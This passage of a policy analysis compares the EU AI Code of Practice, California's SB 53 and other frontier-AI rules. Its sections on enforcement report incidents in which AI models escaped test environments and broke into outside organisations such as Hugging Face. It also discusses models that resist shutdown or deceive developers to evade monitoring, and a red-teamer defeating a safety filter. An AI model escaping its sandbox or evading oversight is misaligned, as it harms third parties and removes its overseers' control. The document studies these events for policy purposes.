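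The AI Office could object at any step, and the developer would have to stop using the exemption if it had reason to think the risk had grown. But the Code does not require developers to compare a new model with the last one that outsiders tested. Requiring this would close the gap with little extra work.

The rule for older models is also lenient. Any model on the market before the Code was published can be a reference, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standards, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In 2025 this rule could exempt a new model about as capable as o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matters less each year, because new frontier models will easily outscore anything from early 2025.

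After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A government institute that tests by agreement, as UK AISI does, has no comparable legal protection.

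### Two lists of risks

The Code divides systemic risks into two groups. Signatories must assess the following four for every model that Article 55 covers:

| Risk | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | making attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much more damaging |
| Loss of control | people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
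| Cyber offence | large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

The second group is much broader, covering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues' examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A developer must consider these when it lists possible risks, but it fully assesses only those it judges to be systemic.

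A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on the model. For example, a model might give women's job applications lower marks than men's. If many employers used it, the harm could be widespread and serious. But a much weaker model or an ordinary scoring program could make the same mistake, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It would then have no duty under the Code to test for this bias, but it would have to explain in its Model Report how it reached that conclusion, and the AI Office could disagree.

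The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as one of the main systemic risks, along with cyberattack, weapons, manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the main list contained only the four risks in the final Code, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks for possible consideration. Automated AI research no longer had a separate entry, and the final text mentions it as a possible source of loss of control.

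Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making legal requirements optional. They argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions fundamental rights and effects on society, so a voluntary code could not treat these as secondary. Digital-rights groups made the same complaint, while industry groups objected that the drafts demanded more than the Act did. The final version cut the number of commitments for the most advanced models from 16 in the third draft to ten, but it kept the four compulsory risks.

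The Code briefly explains the choice of these four risks, citing their nature and sources and the "international approaches" that the Act tells the drafters to take into account. Ministers in Seoul had likewise singled out chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. In their statement, the chairs wrote that the "core component" of the legal definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to capabilities at the frontier. They used this to argue that the duties should apply to few companies, but the same interpretation favours a short list of risks.

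This is a reasonable interpretation of one half of the definition. The other half names fundamental rights, and it would have little effect if developers could always reply that weaker systems discriminate too. A better defence of the short list is that other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination, for example through rules on "high-risk" systems that select job applicants or assess borrowers. But Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some of these rules until December 2027. For a time, developers of the largest models need not always test for discrimination, and some of the rules on systems that use those models do not yet apply.

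The Code covers some forms of discrimination under harmful manipulation. It says that manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including by exploiting people's protected characteristics, such as race or sex. A developer would therefore have to test whether its model could run a campaign to keep an ethnic minority from voting, but might not have to test whether the model gives members of that minority worse medical advice.

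### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that Article 55 covers, so the safety chapter makes little practical difference to them.

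Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about external evaluation, since the Act mentions outside testing only as one option. The Commission never claimed that the Code was the only way to comply, but Meta remains bound by Article 55 for any model in this class. It has to convince the AI Office of its compliance by other means, which may involve more uncertainty than signing would have.

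Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and not those on transparency and copyright, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. Its decision to sign the safety chapter is a little surprising because its own safety framework did not set conditions for halting development or promise full elicitation, both of which the chapter requires in some form.

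Companies that signed the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and continued to do business in Europe, but the prospect of closer scrutiny does put pressure on companies to sign a voluntary code.

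### Enforcement from August 2026

The law gave companies a year before the Commission could enforce these duties. That year ended on 2 August 2026, as planned, although the EU had postponed other parts of the Act. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

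The Commission has strong legal powers but few people to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They had also advised the Commission to copy UK AISI, which had no legal powers but had built a strong technical staff by recruiting leading researchers through personal approaches, quick decisions and pay that was unusually high for government.

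On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready.

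Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions to Euractiv. The Commission asked how developers protected their models from theft, what access they gave external evaluators and how they used the advice they received, and how they monitored a model after release. She did not name the companies. Some developers of advanced models received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

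Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office can require companies to answer a question about access for external evaluators, but it does not have to publish the answer.

### Models that escape during a test

A series of accidents in 2026 showed that tests meant to reveal danger could themselves cause harm, a problem that EU lawmakers had probably not expected when they wrote the Act. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during another test.

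The Commission's language became firmer. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that "the AI Act is fully enforced", according to AFP remarks quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. He told developers that it was "high time" to get their house in order and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

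It is uncertain whether the Act covers such accidents. The Act is mainly a product law, and most of its duties concern models already on the European market. It also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale, so lawyers have argued that the AI Office has no authority over a model still in testing. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but a company could argue that it never intended its test to reach the real world.

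The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission has the better argument on policy, because a model can do the same damage before its release as after. It is less certain that a court would accept the Commission's reading of the law, particularly if the company never released the model in Europe.

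The Code may help here because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and it covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether the companies were keeping these commitments. He also saw a limit to recalling a model, since a company can say that it has shut that model down and is now using another.

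The rules on reporting accidents have a similar gap. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But it filed no formal report on an earlier accident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv.

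The Code is more specific. It gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, but the company still decides whether the breach was serious. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political support, money and expertise. But Virkkunen told the Act's scientific advisers in October that the office had asked, among its first requests, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

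## A duty to disclose: California's SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish how they assess their models for catastrophic risk, and to follow what they publish. The law, written by state senator Scott Wiener, lets developers choose the tests. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required much more, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

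### The bill that Newsom vetoed

The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The procedure would have had to account for changes people might make to the model after training, such as removing its safeguards. The developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely.

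Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. This rule resembled the "gates" that some participants at Bletchley had wanted, but the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could only have challenged that judgement in court.

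From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was complying with the law. The auditor would not have had to test the model. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

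Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in risky settings, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

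Later in the message, Newsom wrote that he would not "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI abilities were developing. He also wanted any purely Californian approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he cited no finding that contradicted the bill, and his own point about small models was a forecast. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. So he made evidence a condition for designing the rules, and hardly used it to question the danger.

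In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from American policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found Newsom's veto message hard to reconcile with the bill, because Newsom had written that "safety protocols must be adopted" and SB 1047 would mainly have required companies to adopt some.

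SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, also casts doubt on his objection to regulating by size. It selects models by the same amount of computing power and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, but the more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers.

### The working group's case for transparency

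When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of frontier models, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025.

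*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. It noted, for example, that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

They also found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Most of this information came from the developers, so the state's knowledge of the danger depended heavily on what companies chose to publish.

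Developers' limited disclosure was a large part of the case for transparency. Bommasani and colleagues cited an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 47% for risks and 31% for measures to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues also recalled how tobacco companies had suppressed research on their products, although they did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. If the state knew developers' safety practices, it could judge whether it needed stricter rules and where to direct its few enforcement staff.

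On testing before release, the group wanted the public to know how much time and access outside evaluators had, and whether the developer was paying them. It also warned that disclosure alone is often insufficient because someone has to check what is disclosed. It called this approach "trust but verify" and, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), described third-party risk assessments as essential. SB 53 followed the group's advice on disclosure much more closely than its advice on outside checks.

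### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later training the developer adds, so an upgrade can bring a model within the law. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

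| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | no | yes |
| Publish basic facts about a model at release | yes | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | no | yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | no | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | yes | yes |
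| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | no | yes |

As the last row shows, smaller developers must report incidents, but the clause that sets civil penalties mentions only large developers.

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

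- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given it too.

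Because the second item includes the words "without meaningful human oversight", it would apparently not cover a hacking attack that did $2 billion of damage if a criminal gang closely directed the model. The EU Code, by contrast, treats large cyberattacks as a systemic risk whoever directs them. SB 53 does not cover discrimination.

### What developers must disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards it then applies. It must also explain how the company reviews those checks and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Other required topics are the use of third parties, the security of model weights and incident response. The company must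 review the framework at least once a year.

The company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card containing this information is enough. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

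The report is due by the time of release. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google could not lawfully have waited 22 days after release to publish its report. Calling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless access is given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to argue for a product open to all free users.

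SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the Bletchley statement did not mention. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. These summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made this kind of information public.

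Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
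- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last can be a near miss.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, the federal government or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. The protection does not cover contractors, which is a significant gap if a company hires outsiders to do its red-teaming. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

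### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it checks for dangerous capabilities, but it does not require any particular test. It sets no minimum for the quality of the questions, the number of testers or the effort put into elicitation, all of which the EU Code addresses. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

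SB 53 also does not require an outside evaluator. If no third party tested a model, the company can report that.

SB 53 does not require a company to withhold a model that tests show is dangerous. A developer could find that its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, publish a summary of that result and release the model the same day. If the developer's own framework allowed this, the release would not in itself breach SB 53, though the company might face lawsuits under other laws.

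Earlier drafts were stricter. Among the changes made "to address opposition concerns," the Assembly committee lists dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

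### Breaking the law by breaking a promise

The strongest clause in SB 53 requires large developers to keep their own promises. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover.

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models without outside testing. The first company's framework promises that independent experts will test every model that reaches its biology threshold, while the second company's promises only to "consider external input where appropriate". The first company has violated SB 53, but the second almost certainly has not. Under the Seoul commitments, the first company would have risked only embarrassment.

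This makes specific promises more credible but also riskier for companies, so it gives lawyers a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also change their promises, and they have 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and their reasons for the change. A company could therefore weaken a rule, release a model the next day and publish the change several weeks later. It would still have to publish the transparency report at release, and a misleading statement in it about compliance would be a separate violation, unless the company made the statement in good faith and with reasonable grounds. But the law does not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as several had done by the summer of 2026.

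The fine is small for companies of this size. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, and $1 million is about 0.2% of that threshold. A company might reasonably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

### The first year

Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites without needing state approval. The first prominent allegation of a breach therefore came from an outside group, the Midas Project, within six weeks of the law taking effect.

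The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such models, meant to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or hiding abilities, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

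Much then depended on how OpenAI had tested for that ability, and the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test and had relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was unambiguous.

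OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it explained it in the safety report published with the model, after it had already decided to release the model. If courts accept such explanations easily, a developer could settle most doubts about its framework in its own favour. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a breach would be particularly embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan it chooses itself and be honest about it.

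In September the group made a second allegation, accusing OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be simpler to settle than the first, because anyone can look for a missing document, but people could still disagree about exactly what OpenAI had promised.

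The most serious known accident of the year happened in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener thought that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

He had a point about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face break-in fits that example well, but OpenAI could still have disputed that it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, since breaking into one company does not necessarily make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely.

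In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards".

Without waiting for an amendment, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in that month and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and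 monitoring. The lawsuit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

Public nuisance law is much older than AI regulation and does not depend on SB 53's list of incidents. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place. If the lawsuit succeeds, a court might impose a duty of care in testing that lawmakers left out of the statute.

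Federal politicians could still override the law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

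### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would, like SB 1047, have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power.

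The version of New York's RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 looks more like SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

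Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. California had twice considered requiring audits and dropped the idea.

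An audit could help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor can see internal records that a watchdog group cannot. But a developer may release several models between annual audits. And if an auditor only checks that a company followed its framework, the auditor will accept a weak test that the framework allows.

### One model under four sets of rules

A hypothetical Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model, Tern, with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to release it worldwide in three weeks. The company endorsed the Bletchley statement, made the Seoul commitments and signed the EU Code.

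In a study with Tern's refusals switched off, 60 novices use the model to plan how to recover a virus, and another 60 have only the internet. In the first group, 33 people (55%) write a feasible plan, compared with 15 (25%) in the second. This 2.2-fold increase exceeds the company's own threshold of a doubling. The company adds a filter to block dangerous questions, but an expert red-teamer gets past it in seven hours. The company decides that few criminals have such skill and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

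| | Bletchley | Seoul | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tern covered? | yes, as a "next generation" model | yes, as a frontier model | yes, above 10²⁵ operations | yes, above 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million |
| Must outsiders test it? | governments see that someone does | only "as appropriate" | yes, with exemptions | only if the framework promises it |
| What must follow from the result? | nothing specified | safeguards that bring the risk below the company's threshold, or no release | an acceptable level of risk, with a safety margin, before release | whatever the framework promises |
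| Who sees the result? | governments, where appropriate | the public, with exceptions | the AI Office; the public may get a summary | the public, in summary |
| Maximum penalty | none | none | $60 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

Under the Bletchley statement, the company has met its responsibilities by testing Tern and trying to reduce the risk. UK AISI could ask to examine the model, but the company could refuse without breaking any specific term.

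The Seoul commitments require more thought, because Tern has crossed a threshold. The company must judge whether the filter brings the risk back below that threshold, and it has decided that the filter does. That judgment is enough to meet the commitments, provided that the company is honest about its reasons.

The EU Code would probably disrupt the timetable. Tern is more capable than the company's earlier models, so it cannot use the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, and independent evaluators have to test the biology risk. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, but three weeks contain only 15. The company must also explain to the AI Office why a filter that one expert defeated in a working day leaves an adequate margin. The office can later restrict the model if it finds the answer unsatisfactory.

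In California, the company can release the model on the planned date. That day, it must publish a summary of the biology study, including the result, and disclose that no outsider took part. It may leave out details that would help someone make a weapon. Whether the release is legal depends on what the company promised in its own framework. If it promised not to sell any model above the threshold until expert red-teamers fail to get past the safeguards, it has broken the law. The attorney general would find a violation hard to prove if the company promised only "appropriate mitigations".

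If the company's revenue were $400 million, SB 53 would require it to publish Tern's release date, languages and intended uses, among other basic facts, but not the biology result. If training Tern had taken only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not apply to it. The EU's duty to evaluate would apply in both cases. If the company kept Tern for its own researchers, Californians would learn nothing about the study through SB 53, although the Office of Emergency Services should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from that use.

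## The 2025 renaming of the UK and US institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, while experts were still drafting the EU Code and SB 53 was still a bill. On 14 February the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. On 3 June the US Commerce Department announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

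Whether the institutes' work changed along with their names differs between the UK and the US, and also depends on which part of the earlier work one looks at.

### Safety and security

When the institutes began, "safety" meant protection from harm by AI whatever the cause, including criminals, careless developers and the model itself. When ministers spoke of "security" in 2025, they meant protection from hostile people, such as terrorists, hackers and foreign agents, and from threats to the state. Many risks fall under both terms, but some fall only under safety.

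| Example | A safety problem? | A security problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives women's job applications lower marks than men's | yes | no, because nobody is attacking and the state is not in danger |
| A terrorist asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus | yes | yes |
| A model resists attempts to shut it down | yes | arguable |

The word "security" in an institute's name doesn't determine whether its staff will study loss of control, so ministers have to decide that separately. A model can resist shutdown without anyone hostile being involved. A security agency might still treat this as a threat, because a model that nobody can stop could do as much damage as an enemy, or it might leave the problem to others because there is no enemy to catch.

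Ordinary mistakes are more like the hiring example. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine to thousands of patients is unsafe, but a security institute would have little reason to deal with it unless somebody caused the error deliberately.

In the British institute's new name, "security" meant the security of the country and its citizens. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had used the word more narrowly, for the protection of AI systems from attack. Under that definition, a model that helped a terrorist grow a virus would not have been a security problem, because nobody had attacked the model. The Congressional Research Service also used the narrower meaning in July 2026, when it described an apparent shift in American policy from safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

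### The British announcement

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name in Munich, three days after the Paris summit ended. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He added that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

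He said they studied how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control. He also gave them new work. A criminal misuse team would join the Home Office in researching crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess the scientific abilities of frontier models, and it would test open and closed models from any country.

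In the UK government's press release for the same announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". A few paragraphs earlier, his department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Both statements could be true only if the institute had done no work on bias, or too little for anyone to notice if it stopped.

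The UK institute had planned to test models for discrimination, which its founding paper listed among the subjects of its first evaluations. Meyer (2025) noted in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, took the other side, saying in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is a fair description of the published tests, since the joint reports of 2024 had nothing on discrimination, but it is wrong about what the government had asked the institute to do.

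So the press release was probably close to the truth about what most of the staff worked on, but misleading about the institute's remit. Ministers had removed from it a subject that the institute had barely begun to test, at least in public.

### Who would look at bias now?

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed UK institute's scope. He said this risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with them. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing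 downgrade of ethical considerations".

Birtwistle's examples support having somebody study bias more than they support keeping that work at this institute. The best-known Australian and Dutch cases involved welfare payment software that was far simpler than a frontier model, and UK AISI would not have tested it under either name. His question about who would do the work was harder to dismiss. Meyer also put it to the government and had received no answer by the time his article appeared.

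Ten days later, Kyle (2025) replied to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither is a team with early access to frontier models, so it was no longer clear that anyone in government would find out before release if a new chatbot gave worse career advice to poorer people.

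Kyle also argued from principle, telling his audience in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". Deciding what counts as discrimination is partly a political judgement, and scientists have no special authority to make it.

But how much a model may help with a biological weapon is also partly a political decision, and UK AISI measured the help and left that decision to others. It could have done the same with bias. Testers can report that a model advises one group to aim for university and another to look for a job, without ruling on whether this is unlawful or even wrong.

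Meyer thought Britain was falling into line with President Trump. The timing fits, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, had told that summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Kyle himself cited public expectations and the wish to make people confident enough in AI to use it. There is no direct evidence that American pressure decided the matter. The new remit also kept loss of control, the most speculative of the old safety subjects, and a government that only wanted to please Washington had little reason to keep it.

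### What the British institute went on studying

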